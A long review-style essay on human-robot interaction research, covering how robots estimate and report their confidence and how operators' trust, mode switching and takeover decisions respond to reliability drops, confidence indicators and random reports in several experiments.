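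Before or during a task, the software turns the results of the checks into a set of numbers and compares them with records from earlier runs. It starts with the performance expected under normal conditions, adjusts that estimate using the outcomes of the most similar runs, and compares the result with the performance the task requires. The robot needs experience of runs in which similar checks failed, but it does not have to simulate the dusty corridor. A failed check could also show the operator what is wrong, which an outcome score cannot do. Progress checkers may detect problems that nobody anticipated, since the robot falls behind schedule whatever the cause.

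Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze, another simulated robot that moved continuously, and a real robot that arranged coloured blocks in order. In some trials they changed the environment or the robot's hardware partway through. They report accurate predictions in all three settings. One of their measures was the robot's average predicted probability of success, calculated separately for trials that succeeded and trials that failed. This is closer to discrimination than to report calibration. A robot that reports 80% before every success and 20% before every failure does well on this measure but is not well calibrated, because all of its "80%" attempts succeed.

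Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot may rely on so many assumptions that checking them all takes more computing than making the decisions. Designers also cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter, and a robot can still succeed when one turns out to be false. For example, the delivery truck's plan might assume that the gang's motorcycles work, but the truck would benefit if they broke down. Cao and colleagues concede that writing the checkers takes effort that could have gone into making the robot better at its task. They also object that Factorized Machine Self-Confidence offers no systematic way to identify all the relevant factors and combine them. The two methods could complement each other, and Cao and colleagues suggest using self-confidence scores as progress checkers.

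Robot vitals, the five signs of trouble that Ramesh and colleagues merged into the health bar, require less computation. Israelsen and colleagues say the method tracks changes in the entropy (a measure of disorder) of the robot's physical signals. The robot does not have to simulate the rest of the task, so the health value can follow conditions as they change. Cao and colleagues regard the vitals, too, as checks on assumptions, in this case about the output of the robot's algorithms. Their own method uses past runs to turn the checks into a forecast.

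Conlon and colleagues point out that the vitals show the robot's condition at one moment but do not predict whether the damage will affect the task. A robot whose wheels are slipping on gravel will probably reach its goal if it is a metre away, but may not if it still has to climb a ramp. The health value could be the same in both cases, so the operator also has to consider what she knows about the route. She should be much readier to take the joystick if there is a ramp ahead.

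### Robots that learn their behaviour

Outcome assessment suits a robot that plans with an explicit model, because it can use the same model for its simulations. A robot can instead learn by trial and error a policy, which is a rule that maps its situation to an action. Israelsen and colleagues warn that the robot's outcomes are much harder to predict if it has learned the policy without a model.

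Acharya, Russell and Ahmed trained deep neural networks to forecast a learning agent's path many steps ahead in noisy surroundings. They scored the forecasts by the chance of an acceptable outcome, ignoring how far the outcome was above or below the acceptable level. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the long-range forecasts of success and failure were correctly calibrated. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a method by Guyer and Dietterich that uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching calibrated probabilities to a forecast. The user chooses a range for the total reward, and the method estimates the probability that the robot's total reward will fall within it.

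Other researchers train a second program to predict failure directly, without simulating the task. Cao and colleagues describe a neural network by Daftry and colleagues that estimates how likely a robot's current sensory input is to cause a failure. Kuhn and colleagues used data on how autonomous cars were moving to predict when the automation would disengage. These predictors are fast once trained, but some need examples of failure to learn from. Conlon and colleagues raise this problem for programs that classify a robot's behaviour as good or bad, because examples of bad behaviour may be difficult or impossible to collect in real applications.

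### When the robot's model is wrong

A robot that simulates itself can predict only what its model contains. In the demonstration with the cardboard box, the robot began each run with high confidence because the simulated floor was empty. In the threshold experiment, a robot with the threshold set to 0 kept its initial confidence when it reached the wall, although new simulations would have reduced that confidence almost to zero.

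A surprise check helps only if the robot can then correct its model. The cardboard box carried printed tags that the camera could recognise, so the software could add the box to the simulation. Without the tags, the robot might have detected that it was out of position, rerun its simulations on an empty floor and again reported high confidence. Conlon and colleagues also mention that a laser scanner or radar may detect an obstacle without distinguishing a cardboard box from a concrete block of the same size, which is harder to drive over.

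The other methods also miss some problems. Assumption checkers test only the assumptions that the designer thought of, and the vitals cover only five signs of trouble. Cross-checks within Factorized Machine Self-Confidence offer some protection, because a poor rating for model quality is a reason to doubt the outcome score. But Israelsen and colleagues call this protection limited, because much of the evidence for every factor still comes from the robot's own model of the task.

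They recommend using the Brier score to compare a robot's forecasts with its actual results. The score can reveal regular overconfidence, but only in conditions where someone has tested the robot. If the robot in the damaged building has been tested only in clear corridors and its simulated laser always works, it could report 85% at the entrance to the dusty corridor, and its excellent Brier score would give the operator no reason to doubt that figure.

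## Experiments on a real robot that fails early, midway or late

When a robot's confidence report is wrong or missing, the operator can still judge the robot by how it has done so far. Her judgment may depend on when the robot failed, even if the overall error rate is the same. Suppose a robot takes four wrong turns during an hour of autonomous driving. If it takes all four in the first ten minutes, she may take over with the joystick and never go back to the autonomous mode. If it takes them in the last ten, she may have stopped checking its route by then and notice only when it is well off course.

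Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University ran experiments with a real robot and chose in advance where on a course it would fail.

### The slalom course

Participants drove the robot remotely through a slalom course and had to pass each gate on a specified side. *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012) describes the two autonomy modes. The robot drove itself in autonomous mode, while in shared mode the participant drove with some safety guarding from the software. The researchers programmed the robot to turn the wrong way at certain points. The spoken warnings described earlier also included the penalties.

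They used four reliability patterns, three of which contained a reliability drop, a planned period in which the robot made more errors:

- A: reliability did not change during the run;
- B: it dropped early in the run;
- C: it dropped in the middle;
- D: it dropped late.

Yanco, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, says participants also had to avoid hitting objects, finish as quickly as possible, carry out a camera placement task and answer questions about their trust. Their pay depended on their time, the number of hits and wrong turns, and how much of the second task they completed. This gave them a financial reason to choose whichever mode worked better.

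The researchers set the workload high enough that participants would need the autonomous mode to finish in time, so the share of time they spent in that mode is a poor measure of trust in this experiment.

Each participant drove several runs, and the researchers varied the order of the patterns between participants. "Early" therefore means early in a run. Only participants who started with pattern B saw the early drop in their first scored run. The others had already seen the robot complete at least one run, so they had formed a first impression of it before the early failures.

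### Changing modes after a drop

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, found that drops in reliability affected participants' trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. A regression on features of the robot, the person and the run showed that trust was more closely tied to participants' actions than to the robot's performance.

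Participants may have blamed themselves for some of the robot's errors, which would have kept their trust ratings higher. People who drove badly may also have been unhappy with the whole run and rated the robot lower as a result. The regression does not distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a trust rating partly measures how the operator thinks she drove. The spoken warnings probably did little to help, because a running total of wrong turns does not show a participant which ones were her fault.

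Kaniarasu and colleagues counted the mode switches in the three patterns with a drop.

| Reliability drop | Mode switches | Switches that followed a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early (B) | 125 | 11 (8.8%) |
| Middle (C) | 181 | 17 (9.4%) |
| Late (D) | 94 | 11 (11.7%) |

Participants switched modes almost twice as often when reliability dropped midway as when it dropped late. This may be partly because a late drop left little of the course for returning to the autonomous mode. Most switches did not follow a warning, perhaps because participants saw the robot begin a wrong turn and took over before the warning came, or changed modes to free their hands for the camera task. Some switches must also have been returns to a mode the participant had recently left.

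Kaniarasu and colleagues proposed two measures that a robot could use to detect a loss of trust without interrupting the operator with questions: the time from the latest warning to the switch, and the number of warnings since the previous switch. People who had accumulated more warnings also took longer to respond to the latest one (a correlation of 0.475). The same people trusted the robot less but spent more of the run in autonomous mode. A robot that counted unheeded warnings might therefore detect low trust, but a high count would not mean that the operator was about to take over. For most switches, the robot would also have no warning to count from.

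The paper seems to contradict itself on how the timing of a drop affected how quickly people switched modes. Citing the larger 2012 study, it reports that people took twice as long to leave the autonomous mode after a middle drop as after an early one. But in their own analysis, the researchers find the slowest responses with the early drop and conclude that people took longer to recognise a drop near the start.

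The first result comes from the team's wider analysis of switching behaviour, while the second covers only switches that followed a warning without another turn by the participant in between. The second result's degrees of freedom imply about 32 switches, divided among three patterns and two directions, or roughly five in each group. The slow group's label, "Auto-B", could refer to switches out of the autonomous mode or back into it. If it means back into it, the two results do not conflict, because people could leave the autonomous mode quickly after an early drop and still be slow to return.

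The wider analysis is better evidence, and it suggests that participants took over faster after early drops. This may be because they watched the robot closely at the start of a run and turned to the camera task once it had driven well for a while.

### Trust during the run and trust afterwards

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that most earlier studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. In their 2013 experiment, Desai and colleagues also collected real-time ratings, which showed that people lost trust after early drops in reliability. The ratings taken after the run did not show this loss. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability. The samples were small. Yanco lists 12 people who drove without a confidence indicator and 16 who drove with one.

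To compare whole runs, the researchers used the area under the trust curve. If *T(t)* is the participant's trust at time *t* and the run lasts *D* minutes, then

area = ∫₀ᴰ *T(t)* d*t*

Dividing the area by *D* gives the average trust during the run, which makes fast and slow runs comparable. Unlike a rating at the end, this average reflects trust that a participant lost and later regained.

Suppose a participant's trust starts a ten-minute run at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. During a two-minute drop in the robot's reliability, her trust falls by 15 points a minute, to 50. Afterwards it rises by 5 points a minute until it is back at 80. She reacts the same way no matter when in the run the reliability drop occurs.

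| Reliability drop | Average trust during the run | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| From minute 1 to minute 3 | 68 | 80 |
| From minute 4 to minute 6 | 69 | 70 |
| From minute 7 to minute 9 | 74 | 55 |

If she rated her trust only at the end, the early drop would seem to have done no harm. But it lowered her average trust the most, because she spent six more minutes recovering from it. After the late drop she had only one minute left, so most of her slow recovery was not measured.

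This example reproduces the masking that Desai and colleagues found, even though the participant is no more sensitive to early failures than to late ones. A smaller area after an early drop therefore doesn't show by itself that early failures are more damaging. To show that, researchers have to compare how far trust falls during each drop and how fast it recovers. Yanco's own summary cautiously states that early drops have a negative effect on real-time trust that differs from the effect of middle or late drops.

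Inertia also affects when an operator takes control. At minute 2 of the run with the early drop, the robot has been failing for a minute, but the participant's trust is still 65. At minute 5, the robot has been working normally for two minutes, but her trust is only 60. If she drives whenever her trust is below 63, she will leave a failing robot in control at minute 2 and drive in place of a working one at minute 5. Her average trust might look well calibrated despite both errors.

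The team's project report on Grantome says that failures have a "direct and immediate influence" on trust. This is compatible with inertia, because trust can start to fall at once and still take a long time to reach its new level. Lewis and colleagues describe a study by Lee and Moray in which a system kept failing and trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then recovered gradually while the faults continued. Rising trust therefore does not always mean that an operator has noticed an improvement, since she may just have learned to work around the faults.

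### Other tests of early failure

The slalom results are sometimes combined with other studies to support the broader claim that early failures do lasting harm. Manor, Parush and Erel, in *Trust Interplay*, summarise an experiment by Xu and Howard (2018) that fits this claim. A robot that performed well at the beginning kept people's trust through later interactions, while early errors led to a persistent loss of trust. This was cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of the robot's performance rather than feelings of closeness to it.

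Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues found a similar effect with a decision aid that recommended answers in a colour-identification task. Over 300 trials, its reliability either rose from 50% or fell from 100%. People who started with the 50% version had difficulty regaining trust as it improved, but in another group that started at 70%, trust rose with reliability. The robot's early drop in the slalom was temporary and came between better periods, so it may be closer to the 70% start than to the 50% start.

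Mason and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the slalom study, found a more complete recovery. Twelve people drove a small robot through a maze marked on the floor while walking beside it. A tablet on the robot recommended directions, which an experimenter secretly supplied. The advice was good in the first and last of the four runs. In one of the middle runs, the robot recommended a needlessly long route, and in the other it led people into a dead end or a loop before correcting itself.

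Most participants rated their trust above 7 out of 10 after the first run. Trust fell during the two bad runs, though not by a statistically significant amount, and rose again after the last run, when nobody rated it 10. Participants ignored only 38 of the robot's 514 directions, partly because it adjusted its advice as soon as somebody left the recommended path. Every participant began with a good run, so the study shows how trust can recover after a failure midway but not what happens when a robot starts badly.

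### Bets on a robot that has just failed

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recovery with money at stake and a much larger sample. They showed 326 online participants three videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a fair coin, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence as positive for bets on the robot and negative for bets on the coin, so scores ranged from −5 to 5.

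In the first video, some participants saw the robot succeed, some saw it fail, and others saw it fail and then succeed. The remaining two videos showed successes. The table gives the average change in score after the first video for participants who saw only a failure.

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and went back | −2.46 |
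| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

The evidence that these failures differ is weak (*p* = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). The last row is also hard to interpret, because 42% of people who saw the flask go into the bin thought the robot had succeeded. Violette and colleagues use "mistake" for the smooth execution of a wrong plan, as in the last three rows. The slalom robot's wrong turns were mistakes in this sense. If the pattern is real, a robot that got stuck at the gates instead might have lost more trust, whenever in the run it happened.

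Participants soon regained confidence in the robot, even after the worst failure. After the two successful videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, and the average score was above its starting level in every group. This is strong evidence that one initial failure need not cause a lasting loss of confidence.

People whose first video showed only a failure still finished with a lower average score than everyone else (3.88 compared with 4.58). The early failure may explain this gap, but that group had also seen two successes instead of three, so people who simply counted the robot's successes would have produced a gap as well. Violette and colleagues did not test a late failure, so their experiment can show recovery from an early failure but cannot compare early and late failures.

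### Repeated failures

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. For some participants, it made the same error each time. For others, it froze, misplaced a piece and failed to grip a piece, once each. Repeating one error lowered trust and perceived intelligence less than making different ones. In a related result, Lewis and colleagues report that faults of varying size reduced trust more than large constant ones.

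An operator can plan around a predictable fault. If she knows that a robot always turns the wrong way at narrow gates, she can take over there and let it drive the rest of the course. The slalom robot also repeated one type of error, but participants did not know where the next error would happen. Their experience was probably somewhere between the two conditions of the puzzle study.

Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and others in which trust fell more sharply after the first failure than after later ones. A robot's first failure may come after an hour of perfect driving, which the slalom team would define as a late failure, so this result doesn't show that early failures are the most harmful. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to keep the number of failures the same and vary when the first one happened. The puzzle study fixed the timing, so it does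 not settle the question either.

### First impressions, recency and inertia

One possible explanation for lasting damage is that people form a first impression and hold on to it. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) supports the first part of this explanation. Participants watched a simulated robot arm in virtual reality and judged its reliability before they had enough evidence. But a hasty judgement does not have to last. The bettors in Violette and colleagues' experiment turned against the robot after one failure and returned to it after two successes.

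A recency effect would predict the opposite. Lewis and colleagues report some evidence that only the latest experiences with an automated system affect trust judgements. If so, a late drop should lower a rating taken after the run much more than an early drop would, which is consistent with the masking in the 2013 study. Violette and colleagues warn that recovered confidence is unlikely to last if the robot keeps failing.

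Some of these effects could appear in a person who has no bias at all. Take an observer who begins with no idea of the robot's success rate and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* attempts with *s* successes, her best estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If the robot fails on its first attempt, the operator's estimate drops from 50% to 33%. If it succeeds nine times and then fails, her estimate drops from 91% to 83%. An early failure lowers her estimate more at the time because she has less other evidence. Once she has seen ten attempts with one failure, her estimate is 83% whichever attempt failed.

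The same formula gives a pattern like the one Nesset and colleagues found. If a robot alternates between success and failure, as in the puzzle study, the estimate falls by 17 points at the first failure, 10 at the second and 7 at the third. Smaller reactions to repeated failures can therefore be sensible, and need not mean that the operator has stopped caring.

This observer weighs all attempts equally, which is correct only if the robot's reliability is constant. In the slalom, reliability changed during the run, so participants had good reason to give recent turns more weight. A late drop should have lowered their expectations for the next gate more than an early drop that had already ended. Giving recent turns more weight may be a mistake when judging a robot's whole record, but it is useful for deciding whether to take over now.

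Inertia fits the slalom results best, together with some recency in the ratings taken afterwards. When trust recovers slowly, an early drop leads to a long dip, but a rating at the end can miss it if trust has fully recovered by then. A lasting first impression fits the slalom results less well, because it should have lowered the final rating too. It is still a plausible explanation for Xu and Howard's result and for the 50% start in Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, where the early experience was bad enough or long enough to shape people's expectations.

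Whether people keep seeing the robot work may matter as much as how they remember its failures. Violette and colleagues showed everyone two successes after the failure, regardless of what they had bet on. In the maze, the robot kept giving advice even to people who ignored it. An operator who takes the joystick after an early failure gets no such evidence, because the autonomous mode is off. She can only find out whether the robot would now do well by handing control back and risking another wrong turn. After an early failure, she could therefore miss the benefit of the autonomous mode for the rest of the mission, even if she would readily have forgiven the failure.

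It could help here if the robot kept reporting its confidence while the operator was driving. Suppose it planned each turn in the background and its confidence rose from 40% to 90% once the corridor was clear of dust. She could then return control to it sooner than her own experience would suggest. But she would have to believe the report, and the failures that made her take over would be a reason to doubt it.

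## Experiments that added a confidence indicator to a remotely driven robot

In a 2013 experiment, Desai and colleagues tested whether operators would act on an indicator of the robot's confidence. Some participants drove with the indicator and others without it. Yanco, Desai, Drury and Steinfeld describe the slalom course and the results in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016).

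### A scripted indicator

Each gate of the slalom was a box with a printed instruction to pass on the left, pass on the right or make a U-turn. Participants could read the instruction through the robot's camera from about 0.9 metres away. Each box also had a reflective bar code. The researchers told participants that the robot used this code to choose its own way and sometimes misread it. The screen displayed the robot's supposed reading, so participants could compare it with the printed instruction. At the robot's top speed of 0.12 metres a second, they had about seven seconds to do so before it reached the box.

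The robot could not read the codes consistently, so the researchers programmed its path, including the wrong turns. They must have scripted the confidence indicator too, since there were no real readings to base it on. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when reported confidence falls, but not whether a real robot could calculate such a useful report.

The indicator's highest level meant that the robot was working as intended, and the two lower levels were medium and low confidence. Yanco lists eight people who saw a "semantic" version and eight who saw a "non-semantic" one. The names suggest that one version used a sign with a familiar meaning, such as a word or a face, and the other used a sign whose meaning participants had to learn, such as a coloured light. The chapter reports the two versions together. With eight people in each group, a comparison between them would have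 had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations.

They also don't report how often the indicator dropped before a wrong turn (*h* in the takeover rule) or before a correct one (*f*). Without these rates, an engineer cannot tell how accurate a real indicator must be to have the same effect.

People with the indicator divided the driving between the two modes better than people without it. They took fewer wrong turns, hit fewer objects, finished sooner and rated their own performance higher. They also switched modes more often and reported a higher workload. The researchers found no difference in trust, which they measured by asking every 25 seconds (about once per box at full speed) whether it had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

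### Two groups of different ages

The 12 people who drove without the indicator had a mean age of 37.4 years (standard deviation 16.3), while the 16 who drove with it had a mean age of 22.2 (standard deviation 4.0). The researchers used an earlier experiment as the baseline, so participants were apparently not randomly assigned to the two groups.

Age probably affected the results. The chapter reports that older participants preferred to stay in a familiar mode, and it predicts that older operators will allocate control less well and perform worse. The younger group would therefore probably have switched modes more often, chosen them better and made fewer errors even if nobody had seen an indicator.

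Of all the results, the younger group's higher workload is the least likely to be due to age. The authors suspect that staying in one mode may have increased older participants' workload, and they describe younger people as better at managing workload. If so, the younger group should have reported less workload than the older group.

The health-bar experiment by Ramesh and colleagues avoided this problem because each participant drove with and without the bar. The experiment was small, but it is evidence for both the change in control allocation and the extra workload.

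### Better decisions with the same trust

With only 12 people in one group and 16 in the other, it is easy to miss a difference in trust. A 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.8 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so even if the two groups' average ratings had been identical, the indicator could have raised or lowered trust substantially.

If trust did stay the same, one reason may be that the indicator never explained the robot's mistakes. The chapter gives the example of telling operators that the robot cannot read labels accurately at certain angles. A participant who knew this could have understood the errors and predicted some of them. The indicator showed only that confidence was low, which gave participants a reason to check the next label but taught them little about the robot.

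The authors also point out that the indicator mostly gave bad news, which could have cancelled out a rise in trust. An operator who takes over when confidence drops will see fewer wrong turns, which should make her trust the robot more. But the indicator also repeatedly warns her that the robot may be about to make a mistake.

Comparing average trust can also miss an improvement. Suppose the robot is unreliable for two minutes of a ten-minute run. One operator's trust stays at 70 out of 100 throughout, while another's is 80 when the robot is working well and 30 when it is not. Both average 70, but only the second operator's trust would help her decide when to take over.

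In *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (2013), Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues proposed measures of how well an operator's real-time trust follows the robot's performance. They expect close alignment to limit both overtrust and distrust, which would make the robot and operator more efficient together. A simple measure would subtract an operator's trust during the unreliable period from her trust during the rest of the run. The first operator in the example would score 0 and the second 50.

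Alignment may also explain why the project's summaries disagree. Yanco's slides list "no difference in trust", while the project report on Grantome says that status feedback "can improve trust" but increases workload. The project aimed to give people an appropriate level of trust, so "improve" may mean that trust matched the robot's performance better, not that it was higher. The claim could also come from another of the team's 19 papers. The slides and the chapter are better evidence about this indicator, because the project report names no experiment and gives no figures for its claim.

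Higher trust would not necessarily have been an improvement. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots*, found that people with poor awareness of the robot's surroundings used autonomy more, and their performance fell even when the automation was reliable. In the chapter, which seems to cover the same experiment, the participants with the poorer view also trusted the robot more, although they rated its performance lower.

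Their control allocation also improved by the researchers' measure. However, the best strategy on this course relied mainly on the autonomous mode, and people who could not see well enough to drive had little choice but to use it, so a better allocation score does not always mean that operators made better judgements. The indicator results are more convincing because errors and completion times also fell.

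The table compares the indicator with the other changes the chapter covers. Its last row compares two groups of participants within a longer experiment.

| Change | Trust | Control allocation | Mode switches | Workload | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence indicator | No difference | Better | More | Higher | Faster, fewer errors |
| Poorer view of surroundings | Higher | Better | More | Higher | Slower |
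| Easier driving task | No difference | Better | More | Not reduced | Faster, fewer errors |
| Operator familiar with robots | Lower | Better | Fewer | Higher | No difference |

Control allocation improved in every row, whether trust rose, fell or stayed the same. The chapter reports no direct correlation between trust and control allocation, and states that studies of other automation had always found one. The number of mode switches was not a reliable measure of control allocation either, since people familiar with robots allocated control better with fewer switches.

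Making the driving easier had almost the same benefits as adding the indicator. The researchers suspect that easier driving left participants more attention for watching the robot. If so, a designer might get a similar improvement by simplifying the operator's other work. But the researchers compared both changes with the same baseline group. If that group allocated control unusually badly, perhaps because many of its members were older, both changes would look more effective than they were.

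### The workload of using an indicator

Participants rated their workload after each run on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The chapter attributes the increase in workload partly to reading the indicator and partly to the extra mode switches. Reading the indicator takes attention throughout the run, even when the operator leaves the robot in control. The takeover rule does not account for this effort. An indicator is worth having only if the benefit of better takeovers outweighs the effort of watching it.

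In the health-bar experiment, the error rate on the shape task nearly doubled when the bar was on the screen. For an operator searching for casualties, a similar increase in errors could outweigh the benefit of avoiding a few wrong turns.

Yanco advises designers to provide feedback only when the robot is failing. The 2013 experiment did not test this advice, because participants had either an indicator that also covered normal operation or no indicator. A test would need another group whose indicator appeared only when confidence was low. Some simulator experiments have tested a related policy, in which a cue appears only when the operator's trust seems wrong.

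Hiding the indicator while the robot works well would give the operator less to read. But if most of the extra workload came from switching control, hiding the indicator might not reduce it much, because she would still see the drops in confidence that prompt her to take over. A blank screen could also mean either that the robot was confident or that the software had stopped. An operator who had taken over would need to notice that the indicator had disappeared before she knew she could return control.

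The chapter suggests that designers who want a lasting effect could instead teach operators the usual causes of low confidence. An operator who knows which viewing angles cause trouble may not need a continuous display to know when to check a label. The chapter does not test this either. *Feedback Methods in HRI* (Agrawal and Yanco, 2018) later studied how different feedback methods affect real-time trust and workload.

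Other kinds of information may reduce workload. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) describes a mock disaster-response mission in which the interface summarised the scene around the robot, using indicators for features such as risks to the robot and signs of human activity. With these indicators, operators reported a lower workload and were quicker to switch autonomy modes. The indicators described the robot's surroundings, not its chance of success. They may have saved operators from searching the camera picture, whereas a drop in the slalom robot's confidence gave its operators a reason to look more closely.

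A robot can also switch modes itself. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 people drove a simulated robot on a search mission. For ten of them, the software could also change modes. It compared the robot's speed with the speed a planning program expected, and decided whether to switch using settings based on what earlier operators had done to improve performance. An alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen message announced every switch.

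Trust increased over the five trials, especially in the group with automatic switching. This does not show that people would trust such a system from the start, because the trials were identical and participants got better at the task. With automatic switching, the operator doesn't have to interpret a confidence figure. It could also help when the operator is struggling, since a distracted driver can fall behind the expected speed, as a failing robot can.

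### Operators who take over well or badly

A well-timed warning helps only if the operator then does better than the robot would have. In the slalom, the operator had to read a label and steer round a box. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied a harder kind of intervention in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. In their experiment, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Participants could intervene once in each system by marking a point for the robot to drive to.

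The robot's movements up to the intervention were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same problems develop. The simulation stopped at the intervention, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would cover. They classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced.

Novices intervened earliest, often responding to an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to free itself and then directed it away from where it had got stuck. The robot covered more ground after help from intermediate or experienced participants than it did alone, but the difference was not statistically significant after help from novices (*p* = 0.13).

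The evidence for these differences is weaker than the *p*-values suggest. The reported degrees of freedom imply that Jiang and colleagues treated all 108 interventions as independent, although each participant made four of them, and that the robot made only one unaided run in each tunnel system.

In one of the four systems, the robot did better without help. Its scripted mistake, a return to a tunnel it had already explored, came near the end of the mission. Few participants corrected it, and anyone who had already intervened could not, because each participant could intervene only once. On a real mission an operator could step in again, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm of intervening too soon.

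The novice results still show a limit of confidence reports. If an operator's help does not benefit the robot, *M(r)* is no higher than *A(r)*, and she should leave the robot in control even when its confidence is low. The novices in this experiment decided when to help, so a prompt might have improved their timing, but it would not have corrected the points they chose. In one tunnel system, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage.

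Novices also seemed unaware of the problem. Among the 19 participants with available confidence ratings, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for intermediates. Such overconfidence leads to unnecessary takeovers, no matter how accurate the robot's report is.

General experience with robots may not be enough to prevent this. In the slalom experiments, people familiar with robots allocated control better but performed no better overall. The experienced group in the tunnel study included people who had used that particular simulator for one to five years.

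Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. Jiang and colleagues did not test such requests, so the answers show only what people would like. Novices' interventions also helped least. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving novices more guidance and interrupting experts less. For the novices in this study, a useful prompt would have had to suggest where to send the robot as well as when to intervene.

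## Experiments with simulated robots that report their confidence

The confidence indicator in the slalom experiment followed a script, and the researchers did not compare it with a less accurate one. A simulated robot can calculate the confidence it reports, and researchers can replace that report with a meaningless one to see whether operators still act on it. Conlon and colleagues did both in a 2022 experiment with 155 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

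### A grid world with craters and debris

Each participant had to get a simulated robot to a goal on a map about 30 squares long. She could switch at any time between letting the robot drive itself and moving it manually one square at a time, or she could abort the task. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure in either mode. Debris pushed the robot into a random neighbouring square, but only when it was driving itself. The map was dark except around the robot and where it had already been, so she could not see most hazards in advance. The robot's planning model included these hazards, so an accurate report gave her information she could not see on her screen.

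The report appeared above the map as a sentence, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." Some participants saw informed reports, which the robot based on 100 simulated runs. For others, the software picked one of the five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", at random. Everyone also did tasks with no report. The totals imply that each person did four tasks with reports and four without, and that about 71 people saw informed reports and 83 saw random ones.

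Conlon and colleagues also varied how well the robot drove. For some participants it followed its plan, and for others it chose about half of its moves at random. According to the paper's description of the calculation, the simulations always assumed that the robot followed its plan. If so, an informed report from an erratic robot reflected how hard the map was but overstated that robot's chance of success.

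Participants earned a bonus that depended on their decisions. Each task started with 5 points. A failure lost all of them, aborting lost 3, and each manual move lost 0.1. Suppose the goal was 30 moves away:

- if she left the robot in control, she could expect 5 points times its chance of success;
- if she drove all the way and avoided the craters, she kept 2 points;
- if she aborted at once, she also kept 2 points.

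Leaving the robot in control was therefore better than aborting or driving the whole way manually if the robot's chance of success was above 40%. Below that, aborting was at least as good as driving the whole way, and safer. Driving only a dangerous stretch could be better still, but the operator had to recognise the stretch when she came to it. If she made ten manual moves and reached the goal, she would have 4 points left.

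### Measuring who drove

To measure control allocation, Conlon and colleagues used what they call control proportion:

(*a*ᵣ − *a*ₚ) / (*a*ᵣ + *a*ₚ)

Here *a*ᵣ is the number of moves the robot made and *a*ₚ is the number the participant made. The value is 1 if the robot made every move and −1 if the participant did. If the robot made 24 moves and the participant made 6, the value is (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6.

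Like the share of time spent in the autonomous mode, control proportion does not show where the manual moves took place. It also depends on how efficiently the robot drives. Suppose a participant covers half of a 30-square route in 15 moves and leaves the other half to the robot. If the robot also needs 15 moves, control proportion is 0. If the robot takes a longer path and needs 30 moves, control proportion rises to 0.33, although the participant has left it the same share of the route.

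### Fewer failures and more aborted tasks

Teams failed less often with informed reports than with no report. They also aborted more tasks when a report was present, probably because participants learned from it that the map was difficult. Some tasks that would otherwise have failed may therefore have been aborted rather than completed. Aborting these tasks made sense under the bonus rules because it could save 2 points. In a search for casualties, the case for aborting would depend on the value of the robot and on whether anyone else could search the area.

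The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the paper suggests. The test treated the outcomes of 904 tasks as if each came from a different person. With a chi-square statistic of 19.8, the difference might well remain significant after a correction for this. But the effect size, Cramér's V, should be the square root of 19.8/904, or about 0.15, which is small by the usual conventions. The paper reports 0.22 and calls the effect moderate. The difference between good and erratic driving was much larger, with a reported V of 0.35.

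Trust ratings also depended far more on the robot's driving than on its reports. People who worked with the good driver rated its reliability and capability about one standard deviation higher. Informed reports raised the ratings slightly compared with no reports, but not significantly (*p* = 0.25 for reliability and 0.06 for capability). These *p*-values are probably too low, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire once per set of four tasks, and the reported degrees of freedom suggest that the tests counted each answer about four times.

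Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants were rating the robot's driving, not its ability to assess itself. A robot that drives badly but warns the operator about it may deserve a low capability rating and still be useful to work with. The questionnaire had no separate scale for the quality of the warnings.

### Following random reports

Participants left more of the driving to the robot when its confidence report was "fair", "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad". Conlon and colleagues observe that people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate.

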